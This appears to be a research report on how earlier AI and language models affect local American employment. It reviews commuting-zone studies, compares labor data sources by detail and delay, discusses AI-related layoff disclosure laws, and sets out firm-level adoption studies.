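Two studies have applied the commuting-zone method to AI, but only to the kinds businesses used before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That AI was mostly software that learns patterns from data to predict things such as which customers will click on an advertisement. It also included systems that recognize speech or images, and driverless vehicles that move goods around warehouses.

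*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2024) covers 2000 to 2020, and *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) covers 2010 to 2021. Both compare the 722 mainland zones used in the import and robot studies. Both find that employment did worse in zones with more exposure to AI, but their results differ on which workers lost.

### Counting people with AI skills

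No official statistics recorded how much AI each zone used. Bonfiglioli and colleagues reasoned that a firm using AI needs people who know certain software. They started with 157 software titles that American employers often ask for in job advertisements, and computer scientists helped them pick out 54 used to gather data or run machine learning. They kept the occupations whose advertisements typically ask for at least two of those 54 and whose training is in computing, mathematics, statistics or operations research. This left 19 occupations, including data scientists, statisticians, software developers, web developers and computer support staff.

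A zone's AI adoption is the increase in the number of its AI-related jobs over a decade, divided by its total jobs in 2000. If a zone had 100,000 jobs in 2000 and its AI-related jobs grew from 2,000 to 2,400, its adoption was 0.4 percentage points, close to the average of 0.38.

Booming zones may hire more programmers and more of everyone else, which would hide any harm from AI. Bonfiglioli and colleagues therefore used a shift-share instrument:

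predicted adoption in zone i = Σⱼ (industry j's share of zone i's jobs in 1980) × (national growth of AI-related jobs in industry j ÷ industry j's jobs in 2000)

The AI study uses 188 industries, compared with 19 in the robot study, which makes it easier to treat the industry changes as effectively random. AI-related jobs grew most in computer systems design, software publishing, and government executive offices and legislatures.

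A one-point increase in AI adoption lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.24 percentage points in the simple comparison and by 1.59 points with the instrument. The ratio is the number of people aged 16 and over who worked in the previous year, divided by the whole population. The estimate was negative in all the main checks, but its size is uncertain. The estimated drop was only 0.67 points before the researchers adjusted for differences between zones in education, industry, and exposure to imports and robots. Adoption after 2000 did not predict employment changes between 1980 and 2000, which is some evidence that the later drop did not just continue an older decline.

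At the average level of adoption, the estimate implies a loss of 0.6 points per decade. *AI adoption and jobs*, a summary by *Economic Policy*, the journal that published the study, presents this as the drop AI caused in the average zone. But the average zone's ratio rose by about three points per decade, and the calculation leaves out the missing intercept, meaning any effect AI had on all zones alike. Bonfiglioli and colleagues caution against using the figure to infer what would have happened without AI.

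### Which workers lost

AI spread mostly through services, and adoption outside manufacturing accounts for nearly all of the effect on employment. Service jobs made up about 60% of the net loss and factory jobs about 45%, while farming and mining gained slightly. About three-quarters of the people no longer employed had left the labor force, the same share as in the import and robot studies.

The next table shows the effect of one more point of AI adoption on employment in occupations grouped by their initial pay.

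| Occupations by pay | Change in jobs as a share of population |
|---|---|
| Lowest-paid fifth | −0.75 points (marginally significant) |
| Second fifth | −0.92 |
| Middle fifth | −0.26 |
| Fourth fifth | −0.28 |
| 80th to 89th percentile | −0.42 |
| Top tenth | +1.04 |

The whole net job loss was among people without a bachelor's degree. Their employment fell by 1.64 points, including 0.62 points from production, construction and repair work. Graduates' employment barely changed because gains in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) jobs offset an uncertain loss elsewhere.

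Some of the gain at the top follows from how the study measured AI. The 19 occupations are nearly all STEM jobs, and many pay well. Since roughly half the population works, one extra AI-related job per 100 workers is about half a job per 100 residents. Graduates' STEM employment rose by 0.58 jobs per 100 residents, so most of that gain could be the new AI-related jobs. This overlap doesn't affect the losses among other workers.

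### Surveying firms that use AI

Huang, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), used a 2021 Census Bureau survey that asked firms about five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. Huang scored each of 47 industries by averaging the shares of its firms that used each technology. An industry where 4% of firms used machine learning, 3% used voice recognition and 1% used each of the other three would score 2%. The highest score, for data processing and hosting, was only 6%.

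Each zone's exposure is the average score of its industries, weighted by their shares of local jobs in 2010. Huang assumed that no firm used AI in 2010, so the level of AI use in 2021 is also the growth since 2010. The instrument combines each zone's 1990 industry mix with the share of European Union firms in each industry that used AI in 2021.

The employment ratio fell 1.25 points more in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th, and the average yearly wage fell about 3% more, though the wage estimate is less precise. In a test on the years 1980 to 2010, exposure had no significant effect on employment, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out an earlier decline about a third as fast.

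The size of the employment effect is hard to explain. The two zones in that comparison differ in exposure by only about 0.17 percentage points, or fewer than two AI-using firms in a thousand. Suppose an area has 28,000 working-age residents and 1,000 firms that employ 20,000 people. One more AI-using firm would be associated with a 0.75-point fall in the employment rate, or 210 jobs, more than ten times the staff of an average firm. The exposure measure averages five technologies, so it understates how many firms use at least one, and AI users tend to be large. But even if five firms shared those losses, each would account for 42 jobs. Some of the effect may well come from something else about the industries in exposed zones.

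### Where the two studies disagree

| | Bonfiglioli and colleagues | Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2000–2020, in two decades | 2010–2021 |
| What counts as AI use | Growth of 19 computing and mathematical occupations | Firms using any of five technologies |
| Source of the instrument | US industries | EU industries |
| Effect of a typical (one standard deviation) increase | −1.0 point | −0.98 points |
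| Sectors that lost most | Services, then manufacturing | Low-skill services and manufacturing |
| Workers who lost most | Lowest-paid two-fifths of occupations | Middle-skill occupations |
| Ages that lost most | 25 to 44 | 16 to 25, and over 45 |

The similar totals are less reassuring than they look because both studies measure exposure through local industries and compare overlapping years. If something else hurt places with many technology and business-service firms, both estimates would probably include its effect. Bonfiglioli and colleagues used a margin of error that allows for links between zones with similar industries, and it barely changed their result. Huang allowed for links only within states, so Huang's margins of error are probably too narrow.

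The studies may disagree about age partly because they divide by different populations. Bonfiglioli and colleagues divided the number of workers in each age group by the zone's whole population. Their figure for people aged 25 to 44 therefore falls when people of that age move away or become a smaller share of residents, even if everyone who remains has a job. Huang divided by the number of people in the same age group, which better measures whether they found work. By that measure, losses were largest among people aged 16 to 25. Huang suggests that some of them stayed in school longer.

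The findings on skill also differ. Huang sees a pattern like that of earlier office and factory automation, which removed middle-skill jobs. Bonfiglioli and colleagues looked for this pattern but found larger losses at the bottom of the pay scale. Huang's low-skill group contains only personal service and farm jobs, so some poorly paid work may fall in the middle group.

### AI use or the location of the technology industry?

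Huang objects that the 19 occupations are essentially all computing and mathematical jobs except actuaries. Programmers in Seattle may build a system that replaces clerks in Ohio, and the programmers' jobs would count as AI adoption in Seattle. *What Economists Are Learning About AI, Jobs, and Local Economies* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, summarizes research showing that AI jobs grew fastest between 2018 and 2023 in places with more STEM graduates and patents, while manufacturing areas lagged. This pattern partly reflects where AI experts work.

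Bonfiglioli and colleagues tested whether the technology sector alone explains the result by removing the tenth of industries where AI-related jobs grew most, which include many of the firms that make AI. The estimated loss grew to 1.95 points. Counting only data scientists also gave nearly the same effect for a typical increase in adoption. But only about one American worker in 10,000 was a data scientist in 2020, so their numbers more likely reflect other differences between places than how much AI local firms used. Removing the industries gives stronger evidence that the technology sector isn't the only explanation.

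Measuring AI by the demand for specialists can also give the opposite result. Fang, Lin and Liu (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, counted AI job postings in Chinese cities and found that wages rose by 0.2% to 0.3% for each additional 1,000 postings. But thriving cities may both advertise for AI specialists and raise pay, so the link may not be causal. The American instrument was meant to solve this problem.

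Evidence from individual firms also looks more favorable. In research that AEI summarizes, French firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 later employed more people, though using it for administrative work had a mildly negative effect. This is compatible with the losses across American zones, because firms that adopt AI may grow by taking customers from rivals that then cut jobs.

### From zones to the whole country

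To estimate the national effect, Huang fitted an economic model to the local results, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had done for robots. In Huang's version, firms also choose whether to pay a one-time cost for AI, which does some tasks more cheaply than workers. Only the more productive firms find this worthwhile.

One more AI-using firm per thousand in a commuting zone lowers its employment ratio by 0.75 points relative to other zones. The same increase nationwide would raise the national employment ratio by 0.14 points and wages by 0.99% if AI did its tasks 27% more cheaply than workers. When Huang varied that saving from zero to 30%, the national employment effect rose from −0.20 to +0.15 points and the wage effect from −0.8% to +1.0%.

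The local evidence therefore can't even show whether AI raised or lowered national employment. The 27% figure averages the results of two generative AI experiments, in which writing became 40% faster and customer service 15% faster. Huang notes that this figure is on the high side for the older technologies in the study, which makes the negative half of the range more relevant. The model also implies that one more firm in a thousand using AI would raise national output by more than 5%, which is hard to believe.

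### How far the findings carry to language models

The older technologies mostly hurt people without degrees, many of them in factories or low-skill services. Language models are best at writing, programming and office work, so the groups that lost before 2022 are a poor guide to who will lose next. Software developers and programmers are among the 19 occupations whose growth counted as AI adoption, but programmers now rank highest on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure.

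The measure may fail for the same reason. In Bonfiglioli and colleagues' model, adopting AI increases demand for AI specialists only while AI does little of their work. If a zone's firms now use language models to write code and hire fewer programmers, the measure would show AI use falling while it was rising. Surveys of firms avoid this problem, but the one Huang used had no data after 2021.

The shift from earlier AI to language models has changed which workers are at risk more than which places are. Both studies found high exposure to earlier AI in Boston, New York, Washington and cities on the West Coast, where exposure to language models is also high. If earlier AI did reduce employment there, a study of the years since 2022 could wrongly attribute its delayed effects to language models.

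The commuting-zone method was also slow. Bonfiglioli and colleagues used survey responses pooled from 2017 to 2021 to measure the end of their study period. Their working paper came out in 2023, and the journal version, *Artificial intelligence and jobs* (Bonfiglioli and colleagues, 2025), appeared online in November 2024, more than ten years after any job losses early in the 2010s. Huang (2024) used adoption data from 2021. The first version of that paper, which covered employment but not wages or national effects, came out in September 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release.

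## Which data could show a local AI job loss, and how soon?

To detect job losses from language models sooner than studies of earlier AI could, researchers need records that are published quickly, show place, occupation and age together, and include the people most at risk. No American source meets all these conditions.

The table compares the main sources. Delay is the usual time between the end of the period a source covers and its publication.

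| Source | Place | Occupation | Age | Delay | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | Nation and states | Yes | Yes | About 3 weeks | Most small groups, because the sample is small |
| American Community Survey | Areas with at least 65,000 people | Yes | Yes | About 9 months | Small places, except in five-year averages |
| Local area unemployment statistics | Counties | No | No | About a month | People who have stopped looking for work |
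| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages | Counties | Industry only | No | About 5 months | Self-employed people |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Metropolitan areas and rural regions | Yes | No | Almost a year | Self-employed people |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Counties | Industry only | Yes | About 9 months | Self-employed people |
| Weekly unemployment claims | States | No | No | Under a week | New graduates, people who quit, anyone who doesn't claim |
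| ETA 203 claims report | States | 22 broad groups | In separate tables | 1 to 2 months | The same people, plus some states' occupations |
| ADP payroll records | Few workers in any one area | Yes, with gaps | Yes | About 2 months | Part-time workers, most very small firms |
| Online job postings | Cities | Yes | No | Days | Jobs that employers don't advertise |
| Online career profiles | Cities | Yes | Estimated from graduation dates | Months | People without an up-to-date profile |

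### How few people the monthly survey reaches

The Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the unemployment rate, comes closest to having all the needed data in one place. It records each person's location, occupation and age, and it includes people who are on no payroll. But the sample is small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), puts it at 60,000 eligible households, the same number as in 1981, although the population has grown by 61% since then. The percentage of households that respond has fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s over the last 15 years. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago.

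Suppose a metropolitan area has 21,000 customer service representatives, 3,500 of them aged 22 to 25. In an average month, the survey would include about six representatives, about one of them in that age group. If employers cut a fifth of the young group's jobs, or 700, the expected number of young representatives in the sample would fall from 1 to 0.8.

Combining months helps only somewhat because interviewers return to the same households. They contact each household for four months in a row, stop for eight, and return for another four. A year of interviews therefore covers only about 3.4 times as many different households as a single month. In this example, a year would include about 20 representatives, three or four of them young.

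The Bureau of Labor Statistics set the survey's sample size to produce reliable figures for the country and each state, with targets for smaller areas only in New York and California. Even the state target allows a standard error of up to 10% in the average number of unemployed people over a year, so if the survey finds an average of 100,000 unemployed in a state, the true number could plausibly be 80,000 or 120,000.

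Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the survey to study AI, although they note that it has no questions about AI. They pooled six months of interviews at each end of their study period and dropped occupations with too few respondents. This makes the remaining estimates steadier but rules out finding a loss in a small occupation.

### Official sources with more detail

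The American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau runs all year, is much larger. Its public records cover about 1% of the population, which would include about 210 of the area's representatives and 35 of the young ones. If the number of young representatives fell by a fifth, the records would include about 28, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Each calendar year's results come out the following September. Places with fewer than 65,000 people get only five-year averages, in which the latest year supplies a fifth of the data.

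The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages is compiled from the reports employers file for unemployment insurance and covers more than 95% of jobs. It shows employment by county and industry, but not by occupation or age. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also withholds any figure that would reveal a single employer's headcount, so the figure for a small county's one large insurance office may be missing. The new figures that Oregon's employment department released in mid-October 2025 ran through June, according to KQEN News Radio's *Federal Government Shutdown Pauses Employment Reports* (2025).

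The Quarterly Workforce Indicators add workers' ages to similar records and count new hires and departures separately. They can show how many 22-to-24-year-olds a county's insurers hire, which is close to what a researcher looking for AI losses would want. But insurers also employ salespeople, programmers and managers, and the indicators count them together with claims clerks.

The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics estimate how many people work in each of about 830 occupations by metropolitan area, but don't break the numbers down by age. Each annual edition combines six rounds of employer surveys spread over three years, so for about three years after a sudden loss, the estimates still include responses from before it.

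Local area unemployment statistics come out faster. The government estimates them with models that combine the household survey, job counts and unemployment claims. PERC (2025), a research center at Texas A&M University, gives the release dates for the August 2025 figures: September 5 for the nation, September 19 for states and October 1 for counties. These figures could show that a county's unemployment rate had jumped, but not whether its clerks or its construction workers had lost their jobs.

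### Faster sources that leave people out

The Labor Department publishes unemployment claims every Thursday for the week that ended the previous Saturday. Initial claims, workers' first applications after a job loss, are among the fastest official signs of layoffs. In *Amid the shutdown data blackout*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, used state claims data to follow layoffs of federal employees, which fell heavily on the Washington area. But claims data miss jobs that employers never fill, and people who have never held a job usually can't claim benefits.

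The monthly ETA 203 report, which states send to the Employment and Training Administration, also counts claimants by occupation. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) combined these counts with occupational employment figures to estimate unemployment risk, roughly the chance that someone in a given occupation and state is receiving benefits in a given month. If a state has 40,000 computer workers and 800 claimants who last did computer work, the risk is about 2%.

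The report has only 22 occupation groups. Data entry keyers, with a potential exposure of 0.89, share a group with shipping and receiving clerks, at 0.50. Some states also leave occupations blank, and California, Connecticut, Delaware and Nebraska account for most of the cases with no reported claimants. Leaving these states out didn't change Frank and colleagues' national result, but it would leave a serious gap for anyone looking for a job loss in California, which has built its own tracker from individual claims.

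Payroll records show hiring as well as layoffs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) uses records through June 2026 from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, with their ages and job titles.

About 30% of job titles are missing, so the researchers fill in what they can from the same worker's other records. The data overrepresent larger firms, manufacturers, wholesalers and occupations with high AI exposure, and underrepresent shops, hotels and restaurants. The sample also follows a fixed set of firms, so it leaves out workers at firms that closed, including any call center company that AI drove out of business. The researchers found similar patterns when they let firms enter and leave the sample, though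 ADP's clients may not be typical of new businesses.

Even a sample this large is small at the local level. It covers 2% to 3% of American jobs, so it would include about 75 to 110 of the 3,500 young representatives in the example, perhaps at only a few employers. If one client moved its call center, the data could appear to show a collapse in the occupation.

Job postings appear within days and usually list a place and an occupation. But they measure employers' intentions, and one advertisement can stand for several jobs or none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intent to fill them. If so, AI could make postings less reliable while also changing hiring.

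Online career profiles show who got a first job, where and when. Frank and colleagues analyzed almost 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to study recent graduates, who rarely appear in claims data. But profiles are current only if their owners update them, and the researchers had to leave out graduates with no recorded job within three years, the group that matters most in a study of missing jobs. The job start dates also end in December 2024, almost two years before the paper came out.

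### How one loss would appear in the data

In January, insurers in one metropolitan area stop hiring young claims clerks. They lay nobody off, and staff leave at the usual rate.

- Within weeks, local advertisements for claims clerks become scarce.
- By spring, a payroll company could see fewer young clerks, if enough of the insurers are its clients.
- Around September, the quarterly census shows slightly lower insurance employment in the main county. Nothing in it indicates that the missing workers are young or clerks.
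- Around the end of the year, the workforce indicators show fewer hires aged 22 to 24 in insurance.
- The next spring, the first occupational estimates with any responses from after the freeze come out.
- The next September, 20 months after the hiring stopped, the American Community Survey shows age, occupation and place together, in a sample that may be too small to confirm the loss.

Unemployment claims would show little or nothing throughout, because the insurers laid nobody off. If they had dismissed 500 clerks in January, claims would have risen within a week or two, and a mass-layoff notice might have come before the dismissals.

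### Where people use AI

Even a clear local job loss wouldn't show whether local employers used AI. The Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they do in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, and publishes results by state and for the largest metropolitan areas. Each answer covers the whole business, so the results can't show which office uses AI or how many people there do work that AI could take over.

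Since 2025, Anthropic has published each state's share of Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population. A state with 3% of Claude use and 2% of the country's working-age people would score 1.5. The figure covers one company's product and includes personal use. It also counts use in the state where the person is typing. When a bank in Ohio buys customer service software that runs on Claude, the software's conversations don't appear in Ohio's score.

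No public source records AI use by individual workplace. Dominski and Lee note that AI companies hold much of the most relevant usage data. The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would create a voluntary channel for sharing it. The data could include the tasks people use AI for and where users are, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), who introduced the bill with Senator Budd. Because companies could decline to take part, a map of only those that agreed could mislead in the same way as a map of Claude users.

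### What employers report about their own layoffs

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people at one site. New York's version covers employers with as few as 50 employees and layoffs of as few as 25 people, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). These notices name the employer and the place and can arrive before anyone loses a job.

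Many job cuts are too small to require a layoff notice. In 2026 a nurses' union said Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx had replaced 12 nurses with AI, as reported in TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). Even if the union is right, a cut of 12 falls below New York's threshold for filing a notice. Employers that shrink by not replacing people who leave don't have to file either.

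In March 2025 New York added a checkbox to its WARN form that asks whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick it must name the technology. By May 2026 more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) again reported no notices citing AI in December 2026.

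AI may have caused layoffs in New York that employers did not report on the state's layoff form. The state changed the form without changing the law, so employers may think the question about automation is optional. They may also be unsure whether a chatbot counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only cause of a layoff.

Data from employers' announcements look very different. Giella reports that Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that counts announced layoffs, found that employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21% of all announced cuts. AI-attributed cuts rose again in November after three quiet months, with consumer goods makers and insurers among the companies citing AI.

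New York has about 6% of the country's jobs, so if the cuts attributed to AI were spread evenly, about 8,500 would have been there. Some would have fallen below the WARN threshold, but it is unlikely that all did. More likely, companies describe layoffs differently to investors than to regulators.

Companies also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. An executive may prefer to discuss new technology rather than falling sales. Frank and colleagues describe "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for cuts they are really making to save money, correct pandemic overhiring or respond to poor business. Because companies may either exaggerate AI's role or stay silent about it, neither the zero nor the 142,393 is a trustworthy estimate of displacement. Even the higher figure is small next to the millions of jobs that private workplaces shed every quarter.

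### Disclosure laws

Other states are trying to get better answers. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to say in their WARN notices whether cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. California's governor signed a similar law, SB 951, on September 30, 2026. Giella reports that it takes effect in July 2027 and requires the state to publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the law doesn't change the 60-day notice period, the penalties or the size thresholds, so smaller cuts will still go unreported.

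In June 2026, New York's legislature went further and passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Reports on hiring could reveal job losses that layoff notices miss. In late August, supporters were still urging Governor Hochul to sign the bill (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

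Several bills in Congress would require more data on AI and its effects on jobs. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require companies and federal agencies to disclose AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department for a public report. Senators Hawley and Warner introduced it in November 2025, and Giella still described it as a bill in December 2026. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would require employers to say whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, add questions about AI to federal surveys and track how workers move between affected jobs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), introduced in June, would put AI questions in the Census Bureau's business survey every quarter for ten years.

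GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a policy brief on six bills from the year to March 2026, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. An insurer that installs AI, loses a large client and dismisses 200 clerks in the same quarter may not know how many of the dismissals were due to AI. A law requiring employers to report that number would produce more figures but wouldn't settle whether they are reliable.

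### Damage to official statistics

The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and interviewers didn't carry out the October household survey. They didn't collect the data later either. Former commissioner Erika McEntarfer explained in Fortune (2025) that the survey can't be done retrospectively, whereas employers can look up old payroll figures.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* reports a November response rate of 64.0%, the lowest on record. A quarter of the households in the sample were taking part for the first time, twice the usual share. A change in the unemployment rate had to reach 0.26 percentage points to be statistically significant, compared with 0.21 in September.

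The bureau has no household survey estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025, and its annual averages for that year use only 11 months of data. Researchers often compare a month with the same month a year earlier to remove seasonal swings, but they can't do this for October 2026 because the survey has no data for October 2025.

Local figures stopped as well. Tennessee couldn't publish its September county unemployment rates on time because it hadn't received the necessary federal data, according to the State of Tennessee's *Release of Tennessee's September County Unemployment Data Delayed* (2025). PERC had to suspend its business index for the College Station–Bryan area of Texas. Weekly unemployment claims data remained available because states process the claims.

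A few months earlier, President Trump had fired McEntarfer after a disappointing jobs report. If people suspect political pressure on the figures, they will find it easier to dismiss a local job loss that the figures show.

### Proposals for better local data

The Bureau of Labor Statistics wants to let households answer the monthly survey online. People might answer differently on a screen than to an interviewer, which could shift the unemployment rate even if the job market hadn't changed. To measure that effect, the bureau proposes running a second survey alongside the first for about 18 months, with a goal of 40,000 eligible households. The plan would cost about $60 million a year. Afterward, the bureau would add households from the second survey to the official sample. If it kept all of them, and they responded at the same rate, the sample in the earlier example would include ten customer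 service representatives instead of six.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposes adding three monthly AI questions to the same survey. The questions would help track AI use nationally, but they wouldn't fix the small local samples. The foundation also wants AI questions in a new long-term study of young people, which starts collecting data in 2027 and could follow their early careers.

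Orrell, Kent and Owen-Smith (2024) propose a nonprofit institute that would combine government, education and business data and work with state agencies to forecast regional demand for skills. These forecasts could help colleges plan courses, but they wouldn't detect a loss that had already happened.

Adding occupations to existing earnings records would probably do more. Employers already report nearly every employee's earnings to their state each quarter, and the Census Bureau links those records to workers' ages, but most states don't ask for occupations. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, urged lawmakers to add them, Roll Call reports. The records could then show almost all of the 3,500 young customer service representatives in the example, while the monthly survey includes one. The records would still arrive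 months late, and figures for small groups would need protection to keep individuals' details private.

Palagashvili also suggested linking businesses' survey answers about AI to their later hiring and wages. Researchers could then check whether firms that say they use AI hire fewer people than similar firms that don't.

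## How can AI's effect be separated from other causes?

Even with better records, a researcher who found a local job loss would still have to show that AI caused it. The effects of Chinese imports and industrial robots were unusually easy to isolate because both affected a few industries much more than the rest, and trade statistics and robot counts showed when and by how much.

AI's effect on jobs is hard to separate from other causes because ChatGPT became available to workers in every industry on the same day in November 2022, and employees can use it without telling anyone. Industries that use more AI also tend to use more of other technologies. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across sectors, the share of firms using AI before 2022 had a correlation of 0.92 with the share using cloud computing and 0.90 with the share using specialized software. Cloud use therefore accounts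 for about 85% of the differences in AI use between sectors, leaving only 15% to tell the two apart. Measuring AI by the share of employment at firms that use it doesn't help, because that measure mostly reflects a few large companies and has a correlation of 0.79 with robot use.

*Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, points out that causation can also run the other way, because labor shortages and rising wages can lead firms to invest in AI. If an insurer buys AI software because it can't find enough claims clerks, its AI use goes up and its number of clerks goes down, but the shortage caused both.

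Exposure scores don't require records of AI use, but they change as employers respond to AI. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored 9.4 million American job postings from January 2021 to June 2025 by the tasks each one listed. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline came from employers shifting their hiring toward less exposed jobs, and 39% came from employers rewriting the tasks within the same kinds of job. The rest came from the two changes combined. Scores from before ChatGPT's release leave these changes out, but they describe current jobs less accurately every year.

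### Exposed jobs have other things in common

The office jobs most exposed to AI often require a degree, and many can be done from home. Many of the employers, especially technology firms, hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates from March 2022. Any of these factors could reduce hiring of young office workers even if AI had no effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations with ADP's payroll records. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 17.9 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. The table shows how also adjusting for other features of the occupations changes that gap.

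| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (marginally significant) |
| All three | −8.0 (not significant) |

Interest rates seem to explain almost nothing. But the measure of sensitivity to them comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected software companies or banks. The result for remote work is also disputed. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job postings and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment.

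Education is the hardest factor to interpret. In the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, no occupation has more than 35% graduates, so there are few similar jobs to compare. If graduates' prospects worsened for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller gap, adjusted for education, is the better estimate. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn in school, so education may be part of how AI affects jobs. In that case, adjusting for it removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the gaps with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range. Data on more workers in the same occupations wouldn't narrow that range.

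### When the job disappears somewhere else

Suppose a New York bank with 1,000 employees buys AI customer service software and cancels its contract with a call center in Texas, which shrinks from 1,000 people to 600. The bank keeps all its staff, so comparing it with the call center, which didn't adopt AI, would suggest that adopting AI protects jobs. Comparing places would also mislead, because AI use rises in New York while the jobs disappear in Texas. If the call center were in Manila, American employment data wouldn't show the loss.

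Occupation-based scores partly solve this because they count the call center's workers as exposed wherever the client that buys the software is. But they can't distinguish a call center whose clients bought AI from one whose clients didn't. A shift-share measure could do so by weighting each client's use of AI (the shift) by its share of the call center's revenue. If the bank supplied 40% of the revenue and was the only client using AI, the call center's exposure would be 0.4. This method needs client lists, which companies usually keep private.

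### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't

Several researchers have compared firms by whether they use AI instead of using exposure scores. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its own work. They searched 198.8 million American job postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", which left 603,152, and a language model identified 131,845 of those as being for such a role. Of the 281,111 firms in the data, 10,433 were adopters, and these accounted for about 16% of the jobs.

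Hosseini and Lichtinger then used LinkedIn résumés to track junior and senior jobs at each firm, and calculated:

effect = (junior change − senior change at adopters) − (junior change − senior change at other firms)

One way to isolate AI's effect is to compare changes in junior and senior employment at firms that adopt AI with the same changes at firms that don't. If junior jobs fell 7% and senior jobs rose 2% at adopters, and neither changed elsewhere, the effect would be about −9%. Anything that affects a firm's junior and senior jobs equally, such as losing a big customer, cancels out. The researchers also compared firms within the same sector. The gap between adopters and other firms was roughly flat from 2018 to the end of 2022, apart from a dip in early 2021. It then widened quickly, and junior employment at adopters was about 9% lower after six quarters. The main reason was less hiring,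 since junior staff at adopters also became less likely to leave. The decline was concentrated in junior occupations with high AI exposure.

Junior employment at firms that adopted AI began falling in the first quarter of 2023, before most of them had adopted it by Hosseini and Lichtinger's own measure. They count a firm as an adopter for the whole period even if it first advertised for an AI role in 2025. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month posted their first such advertisement, so around 500 of the eventual 10,433 adopters had done so by the end of 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, which would be cheaper than laying people off later, but they can't test this directly. Adopters may also have been cutting back for other reasons. They had 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at other firms, and 24% of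 them were in the information sector, compared with 6%.

Their best answer is to compare adopters with other firms before and after each adopter's first AI advertisement. The two groups showed no significant difference in the eight quarters before it. Junior employment at adopters began to fall about two quarters afterward and was 8% lower after eight quarters. A nationwide shock in early 2023 would not produce declines that follow each firm's first advertisement. However, the advertisement is only a rough guide to when a firm began using AI, and some firms may have started long before or after it.

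Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, found the opposite result using workforce records from the same supplier, Revelio Labs. They measured adoption by what 21,559 firms spent on AI through Ramp, which handles company cards and bill payments. Firms that spent the most grew by about 10% after adopting AI, and their entry-level jobs rose by 12%. Firms that spent little showed no significant change.

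The two studies cover different firms, so both results could be accurate. But neither group of firms adopted AI at random. A growing company has more money for AI and more reason to hire, which could produce Kharazian and colleagues' result even if AI had no effect on employment. A company that expects hard times may look for ways to manage with fewer junior staff, which could produce Hosseini and Lichtinger's result.

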